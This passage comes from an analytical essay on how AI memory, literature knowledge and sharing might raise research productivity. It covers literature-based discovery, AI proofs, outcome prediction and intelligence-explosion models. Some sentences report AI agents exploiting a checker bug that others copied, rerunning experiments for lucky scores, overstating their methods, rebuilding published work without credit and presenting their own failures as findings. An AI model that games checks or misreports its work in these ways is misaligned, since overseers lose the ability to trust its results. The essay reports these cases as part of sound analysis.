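*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* calls the two literatures "disjoint" because they shared no articles and neither group of researchers knew about the other. Swanson, who was not a physician, found several more such pairs, including magnesium and migraine.

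DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then tried to provoke attacks with cold. Among patients with no underlying disease, cold no longer provoked an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with an underlying disease did not benefit. The trial supports Swanson's hypothesis, but it was very small.

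The connection between fish oil and Raynaud's was new and plausible, but few researchers followed it up, and it doesn't seem to have changed medicine much. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports that a search some 15 years after the discovery found only five papers on the subject. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and one found no significant effect in patients with a particular blood disorder.

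The same paper shows how hard it is to pick out a good connection. Its program recorded which of 112,805 terms appeared together in 12.9 million entries from MEDLINE, a database of the titles and abstracts of medical articles. Those terms form about 6.4 billion pairs, of which fewer than 11 million had appeared together. But most terms could be linked to most others through a third term. When the program ranked everything linked to Raynaud's by the number of shared terms, fish oil came 1,025th, and with a more sophisticated measure it came 1,512th. The paper points out that Swanson hadn't searched outwards from Raynaud's alone, so he never had to choose from such a list.

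### Patel's puzzle

In a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and so find a cure.

Amodei replied that the models were not yet skilled enough to put their knowledge together, but were getting close. The writer Scott Alexander later answered that people seldom do this either. Someone can know two related facts for years and notice the connection only when something brings both to mind at once. On this view, Patel was comparing models with an imaginary person who notices everything their knowledge implies.

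The writer Gwern Branwen gave a third answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People's minds wander, so they sometimes connect an old fact with a new one by accident, but a model does nothing until someone gives it a task. Branwen proposed a program that repeatedly picks pairs of stored facts, asks a model for connections between them, and has a second model discard the dull ones.

A million facts form 500 billion pairs. Going through them once would cost about $2 billion, at 100 tokens a pair and the $40 per million output tokens that *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Better guesses about which pairs to try would cut the cost, but the second model would still have to recognise a good idea among millions of plausible ones. Swanson's list has the same problem.

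### The superbug hypothesis

In February 2025 Google announced an AI co-scientist, which King describes as a group of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, was one of its first testers. He and his colleagues had spent about a decade studying pieces of DNA that carry genes, including some for drug resistance, from one bacterium to another. They wanted to know how one family of these pieces gets into so many species.

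The elements travel inside particles like those of the viruses that infect bacteria. They build the head of the particle themselves but have to take a tail from a virus, and the tail determines which bacteria the particle can enter. Penadés's team had found, but not yet published, that the elements use tails from viruses of different species. The co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it didn't.

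New Scientist then reported that the system had used a 2023 paper in which Penadés's team described how the elements take tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses of many species. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces had already been published, but in separate places, and that the system had put them together.

He credits both wide reading and a search through possible explanations, which would make the case similar to Swanson's. One important difference is that the researchers had already noticed the puzzle, and by describing it to the system they ruled out almost all the irrelevant connections before the search began. Comparing two days with ten years is also misleading, because the team spent much of that decade on experiments that established the facts and tested the answer.

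### Forgotten solutions and new proofs

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom called this a serious misrepresentation. The site listed a problem as open if Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed.

Finding these forgotten solutions was still useful, since it saves other people from working on problems that are already solved. It is also the clearest case of a model succeeding because of its knowledge of the literature, since the papers often used different terms from the problem list and a keyword search could easily have missed them.

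New solutions soon followed. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124 in Lean, but the website's wording had made the problem easier than the one Erdős had in mind. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 found an argument for problem 728, and Aristotle turned it into a proof that a computer could check. The mathematician Terence Tao, who follows these attempts, warned that the successes were mostly on easier problems and that people rarely report failures. These early successes owed much to search and checking, because a system could try hundreds of neglected problems with little effort and Lean could confirm which attempts had worked.

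Later results in 2026 were much harder. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to check by reading, yet Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version appeared within a week.

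Nobody could have found that proof in a forgotten paper. Alpöge credits a mathematician's direction and then Claude's own work, and automatic checking let others accept the result quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with Lean proofs. They list this among tasks that currently take very large amounts of computing, which suggests that search contributed as well as knowledge. Outside mathematics, Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

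Automatic checking works only if the checker is sound. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

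A long list of guesses is far more useful with a reliable way to check them. If a computer could test each of the 1,025 highest-ranked links to Raynaud's in ten seconds, it would reach fish oil in under three hours. Testing them one after another in 17-week trials, like the one in 1989, would take 335 years. In medicine, then, an AI system has to judge which ideas are worth testing.

### Predicting the results of studies

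Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues (2024) tested that judgement in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They paired summaries of published experiments with altered versions that gave a different result, then asked models and neuroscientists to pick the real one. Models were right 81% of the time on average and neuroscientists 63%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the summaries.

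GPT-4 also did well at predicting the results of social science experiments. In a 2024 study by Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, its predictions for 70 survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The predictions were no worse for experiments that were still unpublished when its training ended. GPT-4 was good at ordering the effects by size but tended to overestimate them.

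Predicting which of two AI research ideas will work better is closer to a choice that researchers face. Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. On ideas about language processing, the model was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, which is about chance. Leading models of the time that had not been trained on the task also did no better than chance on the full test, so having read the literature was not enough.

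These results support part of Aschenbrenner's argument that a system with wide knowledge could avoid experiments with predictable outcomes. They don't show that the system would choose good experiments, because in all three studies people had already decided what to test and the models only had to predict the outcome.

### People and models as theorists

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. The models and people predicted which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the estimated share of women among its authors, go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality, and which pairs of features matter together. They also proposed theories to explain the patterns. Li and colleagues then compared the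 predictions with patterns that a machine learning program had found in a large collection of papers.

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the program, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The combined columns give the scores for the pooled predictions of all the people or all the models.

| Prediction | Average person | Average model | People combined | Models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
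| Single features, race | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Single features, gender | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Pairs of features, race | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

On pairs of features for gender, both groups scored close to zero on average, while people who had published on inequality scored 0.118. The models' clearest advantage was on pairs for race, where participants had to choose from 78 combinations. The models did not do well on the same task for gender, so a greater ability to consider many combinations may not explain this advantage.

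Pooling predictions helped people more than models because people's predictions differed more and their errors partly cancelled out. The models gave more similar answers, as other studies of their ideas have also found. But both groups missed some of the same predictors. The share of women among the authors was one of the best predictors of discussions of race, yet only 18 of the 98 participants picked it. Both people and models mostly looked for features with an obvious connection to the subject.

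The models' theories looked better than they were. Before seeing the results, the models typically drew diagrams with seven causal paths and five hidden factors, while people's diagrams had five and two. Independent raters who didn't know the source preferred the models' theories, but more complex theories did not make more accurate predictions. A research group that chose theories by how impressive they looked would often choose badly.

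After seeing the results, the models changed their explanations 42% more than people did. People changed theirs more when their predictions had been more wrong, but the models' changes had no clear relation to the size of their errors. Revising an explanation is useful in science only if the revision responds to the evidence, and by this measure the models did worse than people. The study covers one subject, and the patterns were correlations, so a theory could fit them and still be wrong about the causes.

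### Choosing questions and recognising findings

Knowledge of methods seems to help models design studies more than it helps them decide what to study. In a second article for DoNews, Yang Liang (2026) describes a test by Free Systems that compared models' study designs with those in the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's beat them 93% of the time. The improvement came suddenly in early 2026, when models learned to find natural experiments, in which events outside a researcher's control create groups that can be compared.

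When choosing questions, no model released before 2026 beat Snyder, the human standard, more than half the time. Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model that did significantly better than Snyder. None of OpenAI's models reached 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some cheaper models. Comparison with one scholar in one field is a narrow test of taste, but the results are consistent with King's view that people are still better at identifying questions that are both important and solvable.

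A much larger survey, reported in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), found other gaps. Evans invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from their own papers, and 6,749 replied. Models that reason before they answer explored a wider range of ideas than those that don't, but no model proposed a null hypothesis without prompting. A null hypothesis predicts that something has no effect, for example that an expensive ingredient makes no difference to a reaction. Such hypotheses can save a field from years of work on an effect that doesn't exist, and scientists propose them more freely than models do.

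The models did worst in fields with competing theories where interpretation depends on context. Automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists, so a system that relies on a model to filter its ideas may discard good ones. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued likely ideas over new ones. Their ratings measure what researchers would welcome, so an original idea might score badly.

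The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards the group sets for its staff. The models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

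In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the tests in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of six models fully met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to learn from the comparison.

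A lack of originality may not be the only reason models reuse ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that models can also struggle to use an idea they already have. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the paper, each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. Sol achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

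Both agents also reran almost identical experiments to get a lucky score, and their reports overstated how new and effective their methods were. Newer models probably had the paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried the technique and gave up after several bad results. Knowing the technique helped, but the models still had to get it working, and none fully matched the original.

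Agents seem better at checking research than at originating it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week project in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found errors when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Most of the experiments involved fairly small language models, so reviewers could easily rerun them, which is rarely possible in biology.

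### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues list an abstraction barrier as a possible bottleneck, and more reading would not remove it. If the barrier exists, a model might seem superhuman only because it recombines human concepts with exceptional speed and memory.

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues on philosophical grounds that computation alone can't discover a new basic concept. A computer manipulates symbols, he says, but the symbols refer to things in the world only because someone with experience of the world has connected them. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) reports his complaint that AI systems often presuppose the abstractions that people credit them with generating. It also explains that new concepts matter so much because they make it possible to think about patterns that were previously out of reach. The concept of energy, for instance, lets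 a physicist compare a falling stone with a burning candle.

To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on just as much text, but with all of it reflecting science before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation, electromagnetism and calculus.

That is probably true, but no person in 1650 could have done it either. It took people more than two centuries, with new instruments and observations as well as new concepts, and the example doesn't show which of these the model would most need. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more demanding comparison with a real scientist. A model with knowledge up to about 1911 would try to find general relativity, as Albert Einstein did by 1915.

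Chess offers a counterexample. Like AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues (2023) found concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people and taught them to four top grandmasters. AlphaZero can't have learned those concepts from human writing. But programmers had given it the board, the pieces and the rules, so it never had to learn how to divide the world into objects.

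King describes an older program, BACON, that raises the same issue. It rediscovered scientific laws by looking for ratios and products that stay constant. For example, Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes 11.86 years to complete an orbit. The cube of the first number and the square of the second are both close to 141, and the same relationship holds for the other planets. A program can find that law by trying combinations, but someone first has to decide to measure distance and time. King thinks no one has yet worked out how a machine could invent concepts that its designers' language can't express.

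The mathematical proofs don't settle the question. Every new definition in Lean has to use earlier ones, so an AI system working in Lean only combines existing concepts. But human mathematicians also build their definitions from earlier ones, and they are still credited with inventing concepts. In mathematics at least, a system seems able to achieve a lot by recombining concepts. Lerchner's argument is stronger in empirical science, where a concept has to refer to something real.

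Genewein and colleagues also offer two counterarguments. Even if the barrier stopped each AI system at roughly human level, large groups of systems might still achieve far more than people. Developers might also overcome the barrier with systems that learn by acting in the world and work from raw measurements. This approach takes time, because a new concept is useful only if it improves predictions about the physical world, and chemical reactions and growing organisms can't run at the speed of a computer.

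### Choosing informative experiments

A system that knows everything published still has to do experiments to find out what nobody knows. How fast it learns depends on how many experiments it can run, how much it learns from each, and how well it chooses them. Knowing the literature helps most directly with choosing experiments.

Suppose one of eight bottles of a chemical is contaminated, and each test takes a week. Testing one bottle at a time takes an average of 4.4 weeks. A researcher who mixes samples from four bottles can rule out half the bottles with one test, and always finishes in three weeks. With 1,000 bottles, one at a time takes an average of about 500 weeks, while halving takes ten. The expected information from a test, in bits, is

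*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of a positive result. For four bottles out of eight, *p* is ½ and the test gives one bit. For a single bottle, *p* is ⅛ and the test gives 0.54 bits.

Now suppose an old laboratory log shows that someone left one bottle open overnight, which makes it 50% likely to be the contaminated one. Testing that bottle alone now gives a full bit of information, and half the time it ends the search. A system that remembers every log would choose this test first. But in real research, scientists rarely have a list of eight possibilities and their probabilities. They estimate these from experience in their field, much of it tacit.

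Machines have chosen experiments for years on problems where a scientist can write down the possibilities. King describes Adam, a robot scientist that studied the functions of genes in yeast. Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, and carried them out with laboratory robots. It then updated the probability of each hypothesis and chose the next experiments. King regards Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Adam had far less knowledge of biology than a language model has, but it could test its hypotheses.

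Li and colleagues mention two recent systems, AUTOCOG and Auto-Psych, which design psychology experiments, run them on volunteers recruited online and use the results to plan the next ones. They have rediscovered and improved theories of known effects, such as why some sequences of coin tosses seem more random than others. Nobody has compared them with people leading the same projects. They also rely on online volunteers, who can answer within hours, while much laboratory work is slower and harder to automate. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

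## How much would these advantages raise research productivity?

### Saved time and better ideas

If a task takes up a share *s* of a project's time and that time falls to zero, the project runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If reading, remembering and communicating take 30% of the time, eliminating them makes the project 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast. If they take 60%, it runs 2.5 times as fast. Better memory can't speed up the project further, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

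The share of time that AI researchers actually spend on communication and reading is uncertain. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into six areas, including communication and studying other work, but left measuring the time spent on each to later research. Surveys of academics give a rough idea. Reading articles took about 12% of a working year in the 2018 Tennessee survey. In a Boise State University study that the anthropologist John Ziker reported on in 2014, 30 academics reported spending 17% of their working time in meetings and 13% on email.

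If all three activities took no time, research would go about 1.7 times as fast. That figure overestimates the gain, since many of those meetings and emails concerned teaching or administration. Checking an AI system's work also takes time. Castellacci and colleagues describe a model by Grafström (2025) in which AI creates new tasks, such as verification, and researchers probably end up working more. If AI saves 30% of the time a project takes but checking adds back 10% of the original time, the project goes only 1.25 times as fast.

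Copies of a trained model also skip the long education that Jones describes. A person who leaves school at 19, trains for ten years and retires at 65 has 36 years for research. With no training, the same person would have 46 years, or 28% more.

Better ideas are not subject to this limit because they change what a project produces, not how long it takes. Suppose a laboratory runs ten projects a year and one succeeds. If it saves 30% of the time on each, it can run about 14 projects and expect 1.4 successes. If it instead chooses better projects and three out of ten succeed, it triples its output without saving any time. In Owen's interviews, setting the direction of research took relatively little time but was crucial to a project's productivity, so the hours spent on a task can be a poor guide to its value.

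It is less clear how much a wide knowledge of the literature improves such choices. A group that relied on Wen, Si and colleagues' trained model instead of human experts would pick the better of two AI research ideas about 30% more often. That is a useful gain, but the model needed training on the task as well as knowledge of the literature.

### More researchers and the parallelisation penalty

A company can also run more copies of its AI researchers. Economists often describe the effect of adding researchers with an idea production function:

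new ideas = *θ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

- *L* is research effort, such as the number of equally able researchers.
- *λ* (lambda) sets how much output rises when more of them work at the same time.
- *A* is the stock of existing ideas.
- *φ* (phi) sets how existing ideas affect the search for new ones.
- *θ* (theta) stands for everything else that affects productivity.

If *φ* is positive, existing ideas make new ones easier to find, as a better microscope does. If it is negative, people have already found the easy ideas and the remaining ones take more work.

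When *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. Estimates of *λ* are usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The resulting shortfall in new ideas is the parallelisation penalty, and it grows with the size of the workforce.

| *λ* | Output with 100 times as many researchers | Output with 100,000 times as many |
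|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 316 times |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 3,162 times |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 5,623 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 100,000 times |

Total output rises in every row, but research productivity falls unless *λ* is 1. At 0.5, each researcher in a workforce 100 times as large produces a tenth as much as before. If better sharing raised *λ* from 0.5 to 0.7, output would be 2.5 times as high with the smaller workforce and ten times as high with the larger one. Better sharing therefore helps a company more the more copies it runs.

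In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a *λ* of 0.75, a value from earlier work on human research, but mention a reason to expect a higher value for AI. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that around half of the apparent penalty for adding researchers arises because the most able people become researchers first, so each expansion of the workforce lowers its average ability. Copies of an AI model are all equally able. If half the gap between 0.75 and 1 disappeared, a workforce 100 times as large would produce 56 times as much research instead of 32 times.

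Sharing could reduce the penalty further by preventing duplication, as the map of theorems did for the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. But copies that think alike may duplicate one another in a way that no map prevents. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues (2025), which found correlations above 0.8 between the errors that leading models from four companies made in chemistry and physics. If *n* agents estimate the same quantity and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent agents:

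*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.8, 100 agents are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones. Agents that divide a task into separate parts don't have this problem, since a lemma needs to be proved only once. In the experiments on teams of agents, the value of communication also depended on the task. AI researchers may not have a single *λ*, and sharing could raise it for one kind of problem and lower it for another.

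A better memory makes each researcher more effective, which has the same effect in the formula as a larger *L* or *θ*. A predigested knowledge base might also raise *φ*, because the burden of knowledge is one reason that a growing stock of ideas makes new ones harder to produce. The other reason is that the easy discoveries are made first, and a knowledge base can't change that. A system that knows every alloy anyone has tested will avoid testing one twice, but it will still have only the harder discoveries left to make.

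### One-off and compounding gains

Many useful tools give research a one-time boost. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier that saved researchers trips to the library. It presumably helped Xerox's staff design the next photocopier a little sooner, but that help was far too small to set off ever-faster improvements.

AI could be different, because better AI can do more of the research that improves AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out when this feedback would speed progress up. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Hinton and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use a version of the idea production function in which *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort:

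growth of *A* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *β* (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and 1 − *β* takes the place of *φ*. Once AI does all the research, Chan and colleagues assume that effort grows in proportion to software quality, because software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Replacing *E* with a multiple of *A* and dividing by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises over time if *λ* is greater than *β*. They define the returns to research effort as

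*r* = *λ*/*β*

If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. At 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it slows.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central values of *r* for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The average *λ* is 1.40 and the average *β* is 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else holds research back.

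The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies wholly above 1. A *λ* of 1.40 is also strange, since it means that 100 times as many researchers would produce 631 times as many improvements, with no parallelisation penalty. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and the method credits the researchers with some of the effect of the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make *r* too high. It could also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

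In the long run, a modest gain in how well AI copies work together could matter more than a large gain in how much each can recall. Suppose a one-time improvement in memory doubles what every AI researcher produces. Every later stage then takes half as long, but *λ* and *β* are unchanged, so progress that would have slowed down still slows down. Sharing that reduces the parallelisation penalty, by contrast, raises *λ*. With *β* at 1.01, an increase in *λ* from 0.9 to 1.1 would raise *r* from 0.89 to 1.09, enough to turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

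The feedback is specific to AI research. For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2.4, which would give an *r* of only 0.31. Also, a better battery or vaccine doesn't multiply the number of researchers. A knowledge base that speeds up chemistry would mostly give chemistry a one-off gain, unless it also helped someone build better AI.

### Counting the same advantage twice

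Some forecasts of AI research already include the benefits of memory and sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much. If 1,000 instances of a model contribute as much as 3,000 people, the measure is 3,000, and part of the difference may be due to the model's memory. Multiplying by three again for the model's better memory would give 9,000, which counts its memory twice.

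It is easy to count these advantages twice by accident, because the same paper lists them separately from its figure for research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of progress, and even their conservative forecast has it growing ten-million-fold after AI matches human researchers. They then say that AI systems could master many fields at once, which is one reason they think slow experiments won't cancel the gain. If their figure for research effort already includes that mastery, the same mastery can't also make up for slow experiments.

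Chan and colleagues instead count AI researchers by token output. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model produces around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. This gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of two million to 200 million. They assume that each one does an expert's work at the cost of running today's systems. Any advantage over an expert would add to this figure, except where quick recall has already reduced the number of tokens a task requires.

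The three advantages also overlap. A system that remembers every paper, one that receives another instance's notes and one that consults a finished encyclopedia can all avoid the same reading. If reading takes 12% of a project, the three together save only that 12%.

### Experiments, computing power, data and waiting

Research also needs equipment, materials and people to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this by splitting research effort into thinking, *C*, and physical work and equipment, *P*:

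*L* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

The exponent of 0.7 is labour's share of research spending in the United States. If thinking grows a hundredfold while laboratories stay the same, research effort rises 25-fold and output, with a *λ* of 0.75, rises 11-fold. Without the physical limit, output would have risen 32-fold. The formula may overstate the gain, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for almost any shortage of equipment. In a real laboratory, the next experiment may eventually be as well planned as it can be, and more thought would then add nothing.

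In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more pessimistic model suggested by the economist Philip Trammell. As the number of AI researchers grows, they run out of tasks that can be done in parallel and are left with tasks that must be done in sequence. Ten million times as much research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" on those assumptions, but they still consider it more likely than not.

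Computing power is the scarce equipment in AI research. Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Whitfill and Wu (2025) suggesting that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. It is unknown whether they have to. Researchers can use very small trials to predict some results at full size, but other techniques work only in large models. A complete memory of past experiments would help an AI researcher avoid repeating them, but it would not reveal how a new technique behaves at a size nobody has tried.

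Data could run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. Biology has fewer quick checks, so a model may have to wait for laboratory results.

Training some large models currently takes three months or more. If each new generation of AI researchers needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast they thought. Developers can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach could reduce the delay.

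### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate. The table shows what each researcher expected. The first two columns of estimates are for how much faster the experimental part of a project would go.

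| Researcher | If experiments had no bugs | If experiments were better designed | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster | 3 to 10 times |

The interviewers summarise the overall range as 2 to 20 times. If output is 900 raised to some power, that range implies a power between 0.10 and 0.44, lower than any *λ* in the table of workforces. But the researchers were not estimating *λ*, and most of them thought computing power for experiments would be the main constraint. One said their experiments were already waiting in a queue.

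Two of the researchers' comments directly concern memory and sharing. One suggested that the AI systems could review the entire research literature and exchange ideas rapidly across the whole community. Another thought that copies with the same weights might coordinate better than people, and so avoid some of the waste in large companies. Neither gave a separate estimate of the gain.

They also disagreed about Aschenbrenner's idea that a researcher who had absorbed every past result would choose much better experiments. One said that competent people already choose nearly as well as possible, that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get, and that past experiments offer little guidance about new directions. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI researchers might find more of them. The interviewers recruited all five through their own contacts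 and think they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

For a larger interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. The 25 included 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming and then gradually does research on its own. One company researcher expected tools to make their coding three to five times as fast. Participants disagreed about what would happen after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

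That difference could reflect what company researchers see at work, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies. The 157 people not interviewed may also have had different views. Like the earlier interviews, these record informed expectations, so they can suggest what might limit AI research but can't show how much any one advantage would raise productivity.

### What AI companies have measured

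The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Until June, they had been doing less work than the people. If an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a researcher's, total effort would be 4.1 times as large as human effort alone, and a *λ* of 0.7 would make output 2.7 times as high. But more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of their output.

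OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since records began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown considerably over that period, which could explain some of the increase. OpenAI says that agents are speeding up its research, but that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than these measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

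Some more direct, though small, evidence about shared knowledge comes from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix problems with experiments. In 2026 attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined. Researchers had apparently begun to get from agents some of the know-how they once got from colleagues. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours this saved, and agents may have replaced the conversations by fixing the problems themselves, which takes programming skill as well as knowledge.

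The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved complex code for running models. All these tasks took place inside one company with the same shared files and tools, so access to the company's knowledge was evidently not enough for the harder programming.

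Chan and colleagues report similar growth at Anthropic. AI wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% had previously taken 26% of people's time and now took none, people could do the rest of the work 1.35 times as fast. The same calculation using the figure for code would overstate the gain, because writing code is only part of the work and people still have to decide what to build.

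None of these figures shows what memory or sharing contributed, because the agents also write code quickly, work at night and run in parallel, and the models improved from month to month. A company could measure the effect of sharing by giving all its research groups the same agents and equal computing power, but letting the agents in only half of the groups read a common store of results. Any lasting difference in the number of useful results would then be due to sharing. A similar trial could test memory by varying how much text the agents keep in view. The experiments on teams of agents used this kind of comparison, but they measured scores on set problems over hours or days, not the output of a research organisation.

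### Papers by scientists who use AI

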